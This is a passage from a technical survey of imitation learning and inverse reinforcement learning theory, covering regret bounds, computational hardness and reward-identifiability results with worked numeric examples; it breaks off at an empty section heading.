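These remedies work best when the learner can copy the expert. If no candidate policy matches the expert, exponentially many queries can be unavoidable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Jia and others on environments with two actions and about 2^H states. For any C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies for which every algorithm needs on the order of C queries to find a policy within 1/4 of optimal. This holds even if the learner can use a generative model or ask the expert for the exact value of any action in any state. With H = 50, C can be about 10¹⁵. Guarantees for cloning depend only on the logarithm of the number of policies, which here is about 35, but they assume that one of those policies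 is the expert's.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

Papers in this field often use "computation" to mean interaction with a simulator. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, for example, call an algorithm computationally efficient if its number of interactions is polynomial in the horizon. If the learner already knows the transition probabilities, it has nothing to explore, and only the calculation time matters.

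In principle, a linear program can solve any zero-sum game of this kind. The obvious program has a variable for every deterministic policy. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, even counting only policies that stay the same at every step. Syed and Schapire avoided this by playing the game over many rounds. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) avoids it more directly by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state.

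They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known basis rewards R_1, …, R_k, with unknown weights. Let V_i be the expert's total under R_i, estimated from the demonstrations, and let x_h(s,a) be the probability that the learner is in state s at step h and takes action a. Written for H steps instead of their discounted episodes, the program maximises a number B subject to these constraints:

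- B ≤ Σ x_h(s,a) R_i(s,a) − V_i for each i, where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps;
- Σ_a x_1(s,a) equals the probability of starting in s;
- Σ_a x_{h+1}(s',a) = Σ_{s,a} p_h(s'|s,a) x_h(s,a) for each next state s' and each step before the last;
- x_h(s,a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes B the learner's smallest lead over the expert on any basis reward. The other constraints ensure that some policy can produce the frequencies. Dividing x_h(s,a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives that policy. The expert's frequencies satisfy the constraints with B close to zero, so the solution is at least as good as the expert, apart from errors in estimating V_i. The same division turns the random mixture of policies that other algorithms produce into a single policy with the same value.

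The discounted version has about SA + k variables and constraints, and a typical solver's worst-case running time grows as the 3.5th power of that number. For 1,000 states, ten actions and 64 basis rewards, this is about 10¹⁴ operations. By the corresponding formulas, playing 17,000 rounds with γ = 0.99, and planning with an error of at most 1 in each, takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, mostly to evaluate the 64 basis rewards for each new policy. Both figures ignore constants, so they do not show which method is faster.

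Syed and colleagues therefore measured running times on an ordinary desktop computer. They used square grids in which the agent moves in four directions and each move has a 30 per cent chance of sending it to a random state. The table gives the average time in seconds to find a policy with at least 95 per cent of the expert's value. The middle columns give the times for playing the game in rounds, with two standard planning methods for the inner problem.

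| Grid | Basis rewards | Rounds, value iteration | Rounds, policy iteration | Single linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.4 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11.1 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear program has the greatest advantage when there are many basis rewards. Increasing their number from 64 to 2,304 on the 48 × 48 grid makes the rounds about 40 times slower but hardly affects the program's speed. On the largest grid, which has 65,536 states, the program is only 2.5 times as fast as policy iteration.

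In these tests the expert was optimal for the true reward. With flawed experts, the linear program did worse than the slower method, which uses repeated rounds. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used an expert that drove fast but often hit other cars and left the road. Averaged over randomly chosen true rewards, the expert scored 8.25, the linear program's policy 8.84 and the slower method's policy 9.83. The ranking was the same with two other flawed experts. Both methods have the same guarantee, so the theory does not explain the difference. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the expert, the linear program makes a poor choice among them.

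### When planning itself is intractable

The linear program needs a variable for every state and action, so it can't be used for very large environments. Researchers usually respond by describing states with d features and looking for algorithms whose data and computation requirements depend on d instead of the number of states, S. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) shows that the inner RL problem can then require little data but still be computationally intractable.

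When the optimal value function and Q-function are both linear in d known features, a number of samples polynomial in d is enough to find a good policy. But no randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even with deterministic transitions, two actions and a policy that may be up to 1/4 worse than optimal. Exploration does not cause this difficulty, because the algorithm can query any state and action.

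The proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is a version of the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in which at most one solution exists. Solving it means finding true-or-false values of v variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables. A state of the environment is an assignment of values, together with a clause that it violates. Each of the three actions flips one variable in that clause. If a solution exists, it satisfies the clause, so at least one of the three variables must have the wrong value. Flipping that variable brings the agent closer to the solution, and reaching the solution earns a large reward. An algorithm that quickly found a good policy would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but the number of features is only polynomial in v. A small modification replaces the three actions with two.

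*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens the result to a running time exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under the stronger assumption that randomised algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT. Assuming more about the Q-functions does not necessarily help. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) assumes linearity for every policy in a restricted set and proves that finding a policy within 0.05 of optimal can still be NP-hard.

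These theorems concern best responses, so they show that a single round of the usual dual template can be intractable, not that imitation itself is. In the puzzle environment, an optimal expert's demonstration ends at the solution. Since the transitions are deterministic, a learner can achieve a relative best response by repeating the expert's actions, which collects the same reward without solving the puzzle.

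The game also raises a problem that ordinary RL does not have. The optimal values may be linear under the true reward but not under other rewards the opponent may choose, so an algorithm that relies on linearity can fail partway through the game. A linear MDP avoids this because its transitions are also linear in the features, so every candidate reward that is linear in those features gives another linear MDP. Kane and colleagues list linear transitions among the few settings for which efficient algorithms are known.

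## Regret bounds for matching an expert while exploring

A learner that explores a real environment also makes its mistakes there. A car that tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre may hit something, and a guarantee about its final policy does not limit the damage on the way. Regret adds up the shortfall over the whole learning period. If the learner plays policies π_1, …, π_K in K episodes, its regret against the expert is

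Reg(K) = max over r of Σ_k [J(π^E, r) − J(π_k, r)],

where r ranges over all rewards with entries between 0 and 1. The same reward applies to every episode in the sum. Suppose a learner loses 4 per episode under one reward for five episodes, then 4 per episode under another for the next five, and nothing otherwise. Its regret is 20, not 40.

The expert's true reward is one of the candidates, so a learner that later picks one of its K policies at random for each episode loses at most Reg(K)/K on average. If regret grows as √K, this bound shrinks as 1/√K.

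### The part that exploration cannot reduce

From N demonstrations, the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state at each step. Let D be the largest error this causes in the expert's value under any allowed reward. *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, treats imitation as the game between a policy and a reward, and proves that

Reg(K) ≤ Reg_policy(K) + Reg_reward(K) + 2KD.

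Reg_policy is the learner's regret against the best fixed policy for the opponent's rewards r_1, …, r_K. Reg_reward is the opponent's regret against the single reward that best separates the learner from the demonstrations.

The proof changes one quantity at a time. Replacing the expert's true frequencies with the estimated ones adds at most KD to the bound. Replacing the worst reward with the opponent's actual choices adds Reg_reward. Switching from the estimated expert back to the real one adds KD again. Under the opponent's choices, the real expert outperforms the learner by at most Reg_policy, since the expert's policy is one of the fixed policies that Reg_policy compares the learner against.

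If both players follow no-regret strategies, their regrets divided by K shrink towards zero. The remaining 2D term depends on the demonstrations, and running more episodes does not change it.

### One small step per episode

The algorithm in the paper, OAL, plays one episode, updates its estimate p̂ of the transition probabilities, and then changes both the policy and the reward slightly. The paper works with costs, and the formulas here use rewards instead. To evaluate its current policy under the current reward, OAL works backwards from the last step:

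Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + b_h(s,a) + Σ p̂_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s'),

capped at H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. The value V averages Q over the policy's own actions, so this is one evaluation and not a search for the best policy. The bonus b makes rarely visited actions look attractive:

b_h(s,a) = 2H√(S·L/n),

where n is the number of visits and L is a logarithm. An action that looks good only because of its bonus loses the bonus as the learner tries it.

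The policy then changes by mirror descent, a method that improves the current score but penalises large moves:

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s,a)).

If two actions are equally likely and have Q-values of 6 and 4, a step size η of 0.1 changes their probabilities to 55 and 45 per cent. OAL updates an action's reward by adding a step size times the difference between how often the expert takes the action and how often the learner does, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the expert takes an action in 30 per cent of episodes and the learner in 10 per cent, a step size of 0.5 raises its reward by 0.1. One formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which would reward the learner for departing from the demonstrations, but the algorithm's listing has the correct sign.

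With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N).

The exploration term comes mostly from the bonuses. They shrink as 1/√n, like AceIRL's widths, but have an extra factor of √S, so their sum is of order H²S√(AK) instead of H²√(SAK). Errors in the learner's estimate of its own frequencies add another term of the same order. The opponent's gradual learning adds only about H√(SAK), by the standard analysis of gradient steps. Facing every possible reward at once therefore increases the exploration term by at most a constant factor, which Shani and colleagues find surprising.

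The demonstration term is KD. The error is largest for a reward whose entries are all 0 or 1, and there are 2^(SAH) such rewards. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once limits D to the order of H√(SAH/N), which gives the formula. Adding up the errors separately for each step instead gives H√(SA/N), which is smaller by √H. If the expert never randomises, only one action per state matters, so the bound becomes H√(S/N). *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this last bound in its supplementary material.

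In 2005 Abbeel and Ng argued that a learner whose only aim is to follow an expert needs no encouragement to explore, because enough demonstrations reveal the transitions wherever the expert goes. Their guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations. Shani and colleagues tested whether exploration helps by running OAL with and without exploration bonuses in a small environment, with 400 random seeds for each number of demonstrations. Regret was consistently lower with the bonuses, even when the learner had already used the demonstrations to estimate the transitions.

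### When more episodes stop helping

The table gives the upper bound on average loss per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, with 10,000 demonstrations from an expert that never randomises.

| Episodes K | Exploration, H²S√(A/K) | Demonstrations, H√(S/N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 10¹¹ | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10¹³ | 1 | 10 | 11 |
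| 10¹⁵ | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

After a billion episodes the bound still guarantees nothing, because no policy can lose more than 100. The two terms are equal at K = H²SAN, or ten million episodes per demonstration. Beyond that point, more exploration can reduce the total by at most half. Four times as many demonstrations would lower the demonstration term from 10 to 5, but the learner would then need 4 × 10¹¹ episodes for the exploration term to match it.

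In Shani and colleagues' formula for experts that may randomise, the two terms of the regret bound are equal when K = HSN. But 10,000 demonstrations are too few for this formula to give any guarantee, because the demonstration term alone is 316 per episode. The step-by-step count reduces that term to 32.

Shani and colleagues describe the demonstration error as independent of the algorithm, which is true only for algorithms that estimate the expert's frequencies by counting. Replay estimation, described earlier, reduces the error by running the cloned policy in a simulator.

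### Trading episodes for demonstrations

Xu and colleagues use a similar correction in an algorithm called MB-TAIL. It begins with reward-free exploration, which takes on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. Like MIMIC-MD, it then clones the expert from half of the demonstrations and uses the other half to estimate the expert's visits in episodes that leave the states seen in the first half. For episodes that stay within those states, MIMIC-MD calculates the visits from the known transition probabilities, whereas MB-TAIL estimates them by playing the clone in the real environment for about H²S/ε² episodes. Finally, MB-TAIL plays the imitation game inside the model it learned by exploring.

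MB-TAIL needs on the order of H^(3/2)S/ε demonstrations, as many as MIMIC-MD, so exploration can replace knowledge of the transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues call this number nearly minimax optimal, but the lower bound they cite, H^(3/2)/ε, is smaller by a factor of S.

For the same environment and an accuracy of 0.1 in total value, again without constants, the requirements are:

| Method | Demonstrations | Learner's own episodes |
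|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate rule for each step | 10⁷ | 0 |
| OAL | 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| MB-TAIL | 10⁶ | 10¹³ |

At this accuracy, OAL's guarantee is worse than cloning's in both columns. MB-TAIL needs nine million fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it needs more than a million episodes for each demonstration saved. That could be worthwhile in a fast simulator, but hardly on a physical robot.

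In a small simulated environment with 100 demonstrations, MB-TAIL came closer to the expert than OAL did with the same number of interactions. The runs used at most 2,000 interactions, so they test the algorithm's design but not the bound.

MB-TAIL's guarantee covers only the final policy. During training, it explores where its model is uncertain and may lose up to H in every episode. A learner could explore this way first and then use the resulting policy for the rest of K episodes. With ε chosen to balance the two phases, the regret from exploration is of order (H⁴S²A)^(1/3)K^(2/3), which exceeds OAL's √K regret when K is large. If mistakes during training cause real harm, this difference in regret can matter more than the total number of samples.

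### Features instead of a table

All these bounds grow with S. To remove S, the learner needs some structure that carries over from one state to another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, assume that the transitions depend on d unknown weights at each step. For example, the environment might be a blend of d known simulators in unknown proportions. The reward is also linear in known features. Earlier analyses assumed a finite table, a dataset that already covered the environment, or special dynamics. Their algorithm OGAP does without these and learns from demonstrations and its own episodes, with a regret of order

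H²d^(3/2)√K + KH^(3/2)d/√N.

The balance is now at K = HdN, regardless of the number of states. The offline version, PGAP, uses a fixed extra dataset instead of exploring. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty where OGAP adds one, because a learner that cannot test an optimistic guess should not act on it. If the dataset doesn't cover the expert's route, some error remains even with more demonstrations or computation.

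A linear MDP instead has transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·m(s'), where φ is a known vector of d features and m(s') is an unknown vector for each next state. The bonus is then proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past visits. If every state–action pair has its own feature, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of past visits to that pair.

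*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) removes the assumption of persistent excitation, which requires every policy the learner tries to gather some data in every direction of feature space. Assuming this avoids most of the exploration problem. The assumption also fails easily, because when each action has its own feature, a policy that never randomises collects no data on the actions it avoids. The paper's algorithm, ILARL, handles discounted problems, with H standing for 1/(1 − γ). It keeps each policy fixed for a while to collect fresh data, and its regret grows as K^(3/4), so the data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴.

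For episodes of fixed length, Viano and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² by changing the order of play. In their algorithm, BRIG, the opponent chooses the next reward first, and the learner then plays an optimistic best response to it. The same learner could have regret proportional to K if it had to commit before seeing the reward. This approach does not carry over to discounted problems, because the analysis there relies on the policy changing slowly and a best response can change abruptly.

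*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, by Moulin, Neu and Viano, achieves 1/ε² for discounted problems too. These problems have no last step from which to start afresh, so exploration bonuses can compound. The algorithm therefore adds an imaginary "heaven" state that gives the maximum reward forever, and treats poorly explored actions as if they may lead there. This keeps its estimates optimistic but bounded. For example, if an inflated estimate is 500, the maximum value is 100 and the imagined chance of heaven is 0.99, the new estimate is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 100 = 104.

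The table compares these results for d = 10, H = 100 and a loss of 10. It omits constants and logarithms, and the reward weights have length at most 1.

| Algorithm | Expert data | Learner's own data | Value of the last formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGAP, blended simulators | H³d²/ε² demonstrations | H⁴d³/ε² episodes | 10⁹ |
| BRIG, linear MDP | H²d/ε² demonstrations | H⁴d³/ε² episodes | 10⁹ |
| ILARL, discounted linear MDP | H²d/ε² demonstrations | H⁸d³/ε⁴ state–action samples | 10¹⁵ |
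| Moulin and colleagues, discounted linear MDP | H²/ε² single feature vectors | H^(9/2)d³/ε² episodes | 10¹⁰ |

Moulin and colleagues let the learner see only reward features, which may hide the expert's actions. They prove that some problems then require on the order of dH²/ε² episodes, even with unlimited expert data. In their example, the learner knows which of two states the expert prefers but still has to find the action that leads there. Their algorithm exceeds this bound by a factor of d²H^(5/2), so its dependence on d and H might be improved, but its dependence on ε cannot. The bound does not apply when demonstrations include actions, because the learner can then clone the expert without interaction.

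Recent work on such guarantees includes *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026).

### Zero regret with the wrong reward

These algorithms all produce rewards as they run, but the last one may not be the expert's, even when regret is zero. In a one-step problem where the expert always goes right, suppose OAL starts with a policy cloned from the demonstrations, which also always goes right, and a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The learner's frequencies equal the expert's, so the reward never changes. The policy update multiplies the current probability of going left, which is zero, so the policy never changes either. Regret is therefore zero in every episode, although the reward is higher for the action that the expert always avoids.

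A starting policy that gives every action some probability prevents this failure. Both players' regrets then have guarantees, which imply that the expert's total value under the average of r_1, …, r_K is within (Reg_policy + Reg_reward)/K + D of the best possible. The opponent could always have chosen the zero reward, so its average score cannot be much below zero, which means the expert does nearly as well as the learner under the chosen rewards. The learner does nearly as well as any fixed policy under those rewards, so the expert does too.

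But the zero reward passes this test perfectly, as does every other reward in the feasible set. The reward that the average approaches depends on the starting reward and the step sizes, and more episodes provide no further evidence about the expert's preferences. AceIRL explores to learn the whole set, whereas Xu and colleagues state that their goal is a good policy, not the reward.

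## Faster rates when the expert is modelled as noisy

If an expert always acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything they do. It can't explain the choices of an expert who takes better actions more often, because that expert would choose at random if every action were worth the same. How often the expert chooses each action also shows how strongly they prefer it, so a learner can try to estimate the reward itself.

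### Choice frequencies as measurements

An entropy-regularised expert maximises the expected total reward plus β times the entropy of each choice. Entropy measures randomness. It is zero if the expert always takes the same action, and ln A if all A actions are equally likely. The best policy under this objective is

π_h(a|s) = exp((Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s))/β), where V_h(s) = β ln Σ exp(Q_h(s,a)/β).

The sum runs over actions, and Q_h(s,a) is still the immediate reward plus the expected next V. An action's probability is therefore proportional to exp(Q/β), where β, often called the temperature, sets the amount of noise. The expert almost always acts optimally when β is near zero and chooses almost at random when β is large.

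Economists reach the same formula without assuming that people value randomness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that an optimal policy generally takes one fixed action in each state, so choices that look random need an explanation. Economic models assume that each action also has a payoff that the person sees but the analyst does not. If these payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a person who always optimises will appear to the analyst to follow the formula above.

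With two actions a and b, the formula gives

ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = (Q(a) − Q(b))/β.

In the two-room house, suppose the upper room gives a reward of 1 and the lower room −1, so that going right is worth 0.2 more than going left. With β = 0.1, the expert goes right 88 per cent of the time. If the gap were 0.4, the expert would go right 98 per cent of the time. An always-optimal expert would go right every time in both cases, so the learner could infer only that the gap is not negative. A learner who knows β can work out from the 88 per cent that the gap is 0.2.

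Across a whole environment, this turns the S(A−1)H inequalities of the feasible set into equations, at least for states the expert can reach. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the space of candidate rewards shrinks from 20,000 dimensions to 2,000.

### What the frequencies cannot reveal

The remaining freedom comes from the terms V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s')] in the explicit form of a feasible reward. Changing the values V_h, which is called potential shaping, leaves the noisy expert's policy unchanged too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the only other changes that preserve the distribution of trajectories are changes to rewards for states and actions that never occur.

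The expert in the house might therefore care about the rooms, or might get a reward of 0.2 for going right and nothing for either room. Under either reward, the expert goes right 88 per cent of the time. As before, the two rewards favour different actions if the house is rebuilt so that left usually leads upstairs. Watching the same expert in a second environment can distinguish them, and so can prior knowledge. For example, if we know that the reward depends only on the room, the two rooms' rewards must differ by 2.

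One compatible reward, β ln π(a|s), can be computed without planning. Under it, every V_h is zero and the best policy is π itself. Anyone who has cloned the expert can write this reward down, so reproducing the expert's behaviour is weak evidence that a reward is correct.

### Two losses and the role of luck

The two fitting methods of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, mentioned earlier, minimise different losses over N demonstrations. Let J*(r) be the highest value, including the entropy bonus, that any policy can achieve under reward r. The min-max loss of one demonstration is

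J*(r) − Σ r_h(s_h,a_h),

where the sum runs over the recorded steps. The maximum-likelihood loss is

−Σ ln π_h(a_h|s_h),

where π is the soft-optimal policy for r, meaning the policy given by the exponential formula. Minimising this loss is log-loss cloning restricted to policies that some candidate reward would produce.

The logarithm of the policy formula links the two losses. At each step, −β ln π_h(a_h|s_h) equals V_h(s_h) − r_h(s_h,a_h) − E[V_{h+1}(s')]. Summing over an episode gives

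β × likelihood loss = min-max loss + luck.

Luck is the sum of V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − E[V_{h+1}(s')] over all transitions, including the random draw of the start state. It measures how much better the environment's random outcomes were than expected. Its average is zero whatever policy the expert follows, so the two losses agree in expectation, up to the factor β. If the start state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, luck is always zero and the losses agree on every dataset.

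When transitions are random, chance affects the min-max and likelihood losses differently. Suppose the upper room gives a reward of θ and the lower room −θ, and that of ten demonstrations that go right, seven end upstairs instead of the expected six. The average room reward is then 0.4θ instead of 0.2θ. This lowers the min-max loss by 0.2θ, which favours a larger θ even though the extra visit upstairs has nothing to do with the expert's preferences. The extra visit doesn't affect the likelihood loss, which scores only the choice of action in each state.

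The min-max loss is easier to minimise because it is convex in the reward, so every local minimum is a global one. For any fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward. J*(r) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, which makes it convex. Subtracting the expert's total, which is also linear, keeps the loss convex.

The likelihood loss can lack this property when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and β = 1. The episode starts in x, where a leads to y and b leads to either state with equal probability. At the second step, a gives a reward of θ_x in x and θ_y in y, and b gives no reward. In the only demonstration, the expert takes b, arrives in y and then takes a. The losses at three points on a straight line are as follows.

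| θ_x | θ_y | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle point has the highest loss, so the loss function is not convex. Methods that move steadily downhill are therefore not guaranteed in general to find the best reward.

### How curvature produces the rate 1/N

Earlier analyses of min-max IRL bounded the excess loss at order 1/√N, with quadratic dependence on the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve the rate to 1/N by using the shape of the loss near its minimum. They assume that the reward is θ·φ, where φ is a vector of d known features and θ holds the unknown weights.

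J* does not depend on the demonstrations, so sampling error affects only the linear part of the loss. The loss on the data equals the expected loss minus θ·Δ, where Δ is the error in the expert's average feature totals and shrinks as 1/√N. If the expected loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, this term shifts the lowest point by an amount proportional to Δ. The expected loss at the shifted point then exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to Δ², which shrinks as 1/N.

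Suppose the only unknown in the house example is the reward x for going right, and its true value is 0.2. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is β ln(1 + exp(x/β)) − 0.881x, and its curvature at the minimum is 0.881 × 0.119/β, or about 1.05. With 100 demonstrations, the observed frequency of going right is typically wrong by 0.032, which shifts the estimate of x by 0.031 and raises the loss by 0.0005. With 10,000 demonstrations, the estimate shifts by 0.0031 and the loss rises by 0.000005. For an expert who never errs, the loss would be max(x, 0) − x, which is flat at zero for every positive x, so more data would not narrow the answer.

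The excess loss has a direct interpretation. If some candidate reward explains the expert exactly, dividing the excess loss by β gives the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole episodes and the learner's. Once N passes a threshold, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

- the squared error in θ, weighted by the curvature in each direction, is at most of order d* ln(1/δ)/N;
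- the trajectory KL divergence exceeds that of the best candidate reward by at most order d* ln(1/δ)/(βN).

Both bounds also have a smaller term of order 1/N². The effective dimension d* measures the variance of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature. If the dynamics are deterministic and some candidate reward explains the expert, then d* = βd, so the KL divergence is of order d/N. This leading term does not contain the number of states, actions or steps.

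The theorem requires the loss to have positive curvature in every direction of θ. The curvature is zero exactly in the directions where changing θ amounts to potential shaping, so this condition is equivalent to the features ruling out shaping. Unlike some earlier results on recovering parameters, the theorem does not require the expert to visit every state with some minimum probability. The proof also needs the curvature to change slowly as θ moves, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour establish using a property called pseudo-self-concordance. Otherwise, the quadratic approximation to the loss would be accurate only in the limit of infinite data.

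Their lower bound shows that the parameter rate cannot improve in the deterministic case. Even if a learner knows θ to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for some θ in that neighbourhood its squared error will be at least cβd/N with probability one half, once N is large enough. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, while the standard large-sample formula gives an average error of βd/N. The two therefore depend on β, d and N in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about 7,000.

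### What is faster and what is not

Both quantities in the theorem are squares or behave like squares, so the error in θ and the bound on the loss in value still shrink only as 1/√N. In the house, a frequency error of 0.032 changes the learner's value by 0.0065. A hundred times as many demonstrations reduce this change by a factor of ten and the KL divergence by a factor of a hundred.

Cloning achieves the same rate without any noise model. Foster and colleagues had already shown that the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the cloned policy's trajectories shrinks as 1/N. For a policy class with d suitable features, their bound is also of order d/N. So the improvement over earlier IRL bounds comes largely from a sharper analysis of an existing method. What the noise model adds is a way to infer the size of preferences, which is impossible from any number of demonstrations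 by an always-optimal expert.

Even that depends on the expert making enough mistakes. With the constants in the proof, the threshold for the house with unknown x is about 700 demonstrations at δ = 0.05. If going right were worth 1 instead of 0.2, the expert would go left only about once in 22,000 episodes, and the threshold would rise to 1.6 million demonstrations. A second version of the theorem has no threshold, but its bound on the KL divergence has an extra factor that can grow as 1/β.

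The horizon H has its effect through the same threshold, which contains the square of the largest possible sum of feature advantages over an episode. Under deterministic dynamics, this sum is at most twice the largest feature total. Under random dynamics, the general bound is H times larger, so the threshold can grow by a factor of H².

### The price of random transitions

Random transitions also increase d*, because the min-max loss treats chance outcomes as evidence of the expert's preferences. For example, let the room rewards be θ and −θ again, with a true θ of 1 and no reward for the move itself. The room an episode ends in is almost a coin toss, with a variance of 0.97. But θ affects the expert's choice only through the gap of 0.2θ, so the curvature is 0.042. This gives d* = 23, compared with 0.1 in a deterministic environment.

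According to the large-sample formulas, estimating θ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 55,000 demonstrations with the min-max loss and 240 with the likelihood loss. With only 100 demonstrations, the min-max method fails completely more than 40 per cent of the time, and its estimate goes to the edge of the allowed range. This happens when the observed average room score, counting 1 for upstairs and −1 for downstairs, reaches or exceeds 0.2, because no policy can achieve an average above 0.2.

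In this house the likelihood loss is convex, so there is no reason to prefer the min-max loss. In general, the likelihood loss uses the data better but is harder to minimise than the min-max loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can combine both advantages when the dynamics are random, even with finitely many states.

### Access to the environment

The theorem's 1/N rate accounts for the number of demonstrations but not for computation. It assumes that the learner has found the exact minimum of the loss. The loss includes J*(r), so evaluating it requires solving an entropy-regularised version of the inner RL problem for each candidate reward.

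Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also reduce the minimisation to the game between a policy and a reward. With small policy updates like those of OAL, the average reward after K rounds can have an optimisation error of order 1/√K. To match a statistical error of order 1/N, K must then be of order N², or about a million rounds for 1,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

### Rewards from classification and regression

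Two papers from 2025 avoid the inner RL problem by first estimating the expert's policy and then calculating a compatible reward from it. Both use a discount factor γ. Since shaping still leaves many compatible rewards, each paper adds a rule for choosing one.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. For a single decision with β = 0.1, where the expert goes right 88 per cent of the time and left 12 per cent, this gives a reward of 0.024 for right and −0.176 for left. The two rewards differ by 0.2, and the expert's average reward is zero.

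*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead asks the user for outside information, such as an action that is known to earn nothing. More generally, the user supplies a reference policy μ and its average reward g(s) in each state. The algorithm, GenPQR, sets β to 1 and trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions. It then solves

Q(s,a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s',a')],

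where a' follows μ, and returns r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s)Q(s,a') + g(s). Because μ is fixed, the equation is linear and involves no search for an optimal policy. Repeated regression on recorded transitions can solve it approximately.

The table compares the guarantees, omitting logarithms and some constants. D, D_π and D_Q measure the complexity of the classes used for the policy or the Q-function, and τ is the number of steps after which the expert's trajectory barely depends on its starting point.

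| Method | Expert data | Squared reward error | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max IRL | N episodes | d*/N, in θ | Features that exclude shaping; planning for each candidate |
| Least-squares reward | One trajectory of N steps | Dτ/N | Minimum probability for every action; known transitions |
| GenPQR | N transitions | (D_Q + D_π/p)/N | Minimum probability p; data that cover the reference policy |

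All three rates are of order 1/N, but what is counted differs from row to row, so the formulas can't be used to rank the methods. The last two also assume that the chosen classes can represent the quantities being estimated. Learning is slower without such a compact class. If the Q-function has m degrees of smoothness in k continuous state variables, Belomestny and colleagues obtain a squared error of order N^(−2m/(k+2m)). With m = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for two variables and about 3,200 times as much for ten. A lower bound has the same power of N, but it applies to rewards with a fixed shaping term instead of one chosen by least squares.

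The minimum probabilities matter again because strong preferences are hard to measure. GenPQR's data requirement grows as 1/p, where p is the minimum probability, so an action the expert takes once in a thousand times gives a factor of 1,000. Belomestny and colleagues make a similar conversion from policy error to reward error with a factor that grows only as log(1/p), so GenPQR's larger factor may come from a weakness in its proof.

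If the transitions are unknown, the least-squares method needs a second trajectory from the expert. It uses this trajectory to estimate the reward with a set of basis functions, making a small update after each transition. The calculation is practical, but the error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10⁸ at γ = 0.99.

In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, GenPQR's mean squared error stayed below 0.5 as the number of actions rose to 40. The error of DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on observations of one reference action, rose above 4. The true reward satisfied the supplied normalisation, so the simulations tested the estimation but not the choice of normalisation.

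That choice can determine which reward is recovered. Suppose a user of the two-room house specifies that going left earns nothing, and that some action in each room also earns nothing. GenPQR would return a reward under which the rooms are worthless and the expert enjoys going right. This reward explains the behaviour, but if the expert actually cares about the rooms, it leads to the wrong choices after the rebuilding. The same paper proves that any compatible reward, including ln π, correctly compares policies while the transitions stay the same, so the normalisation matters most when the environment changes.

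### When the noise model is wrong

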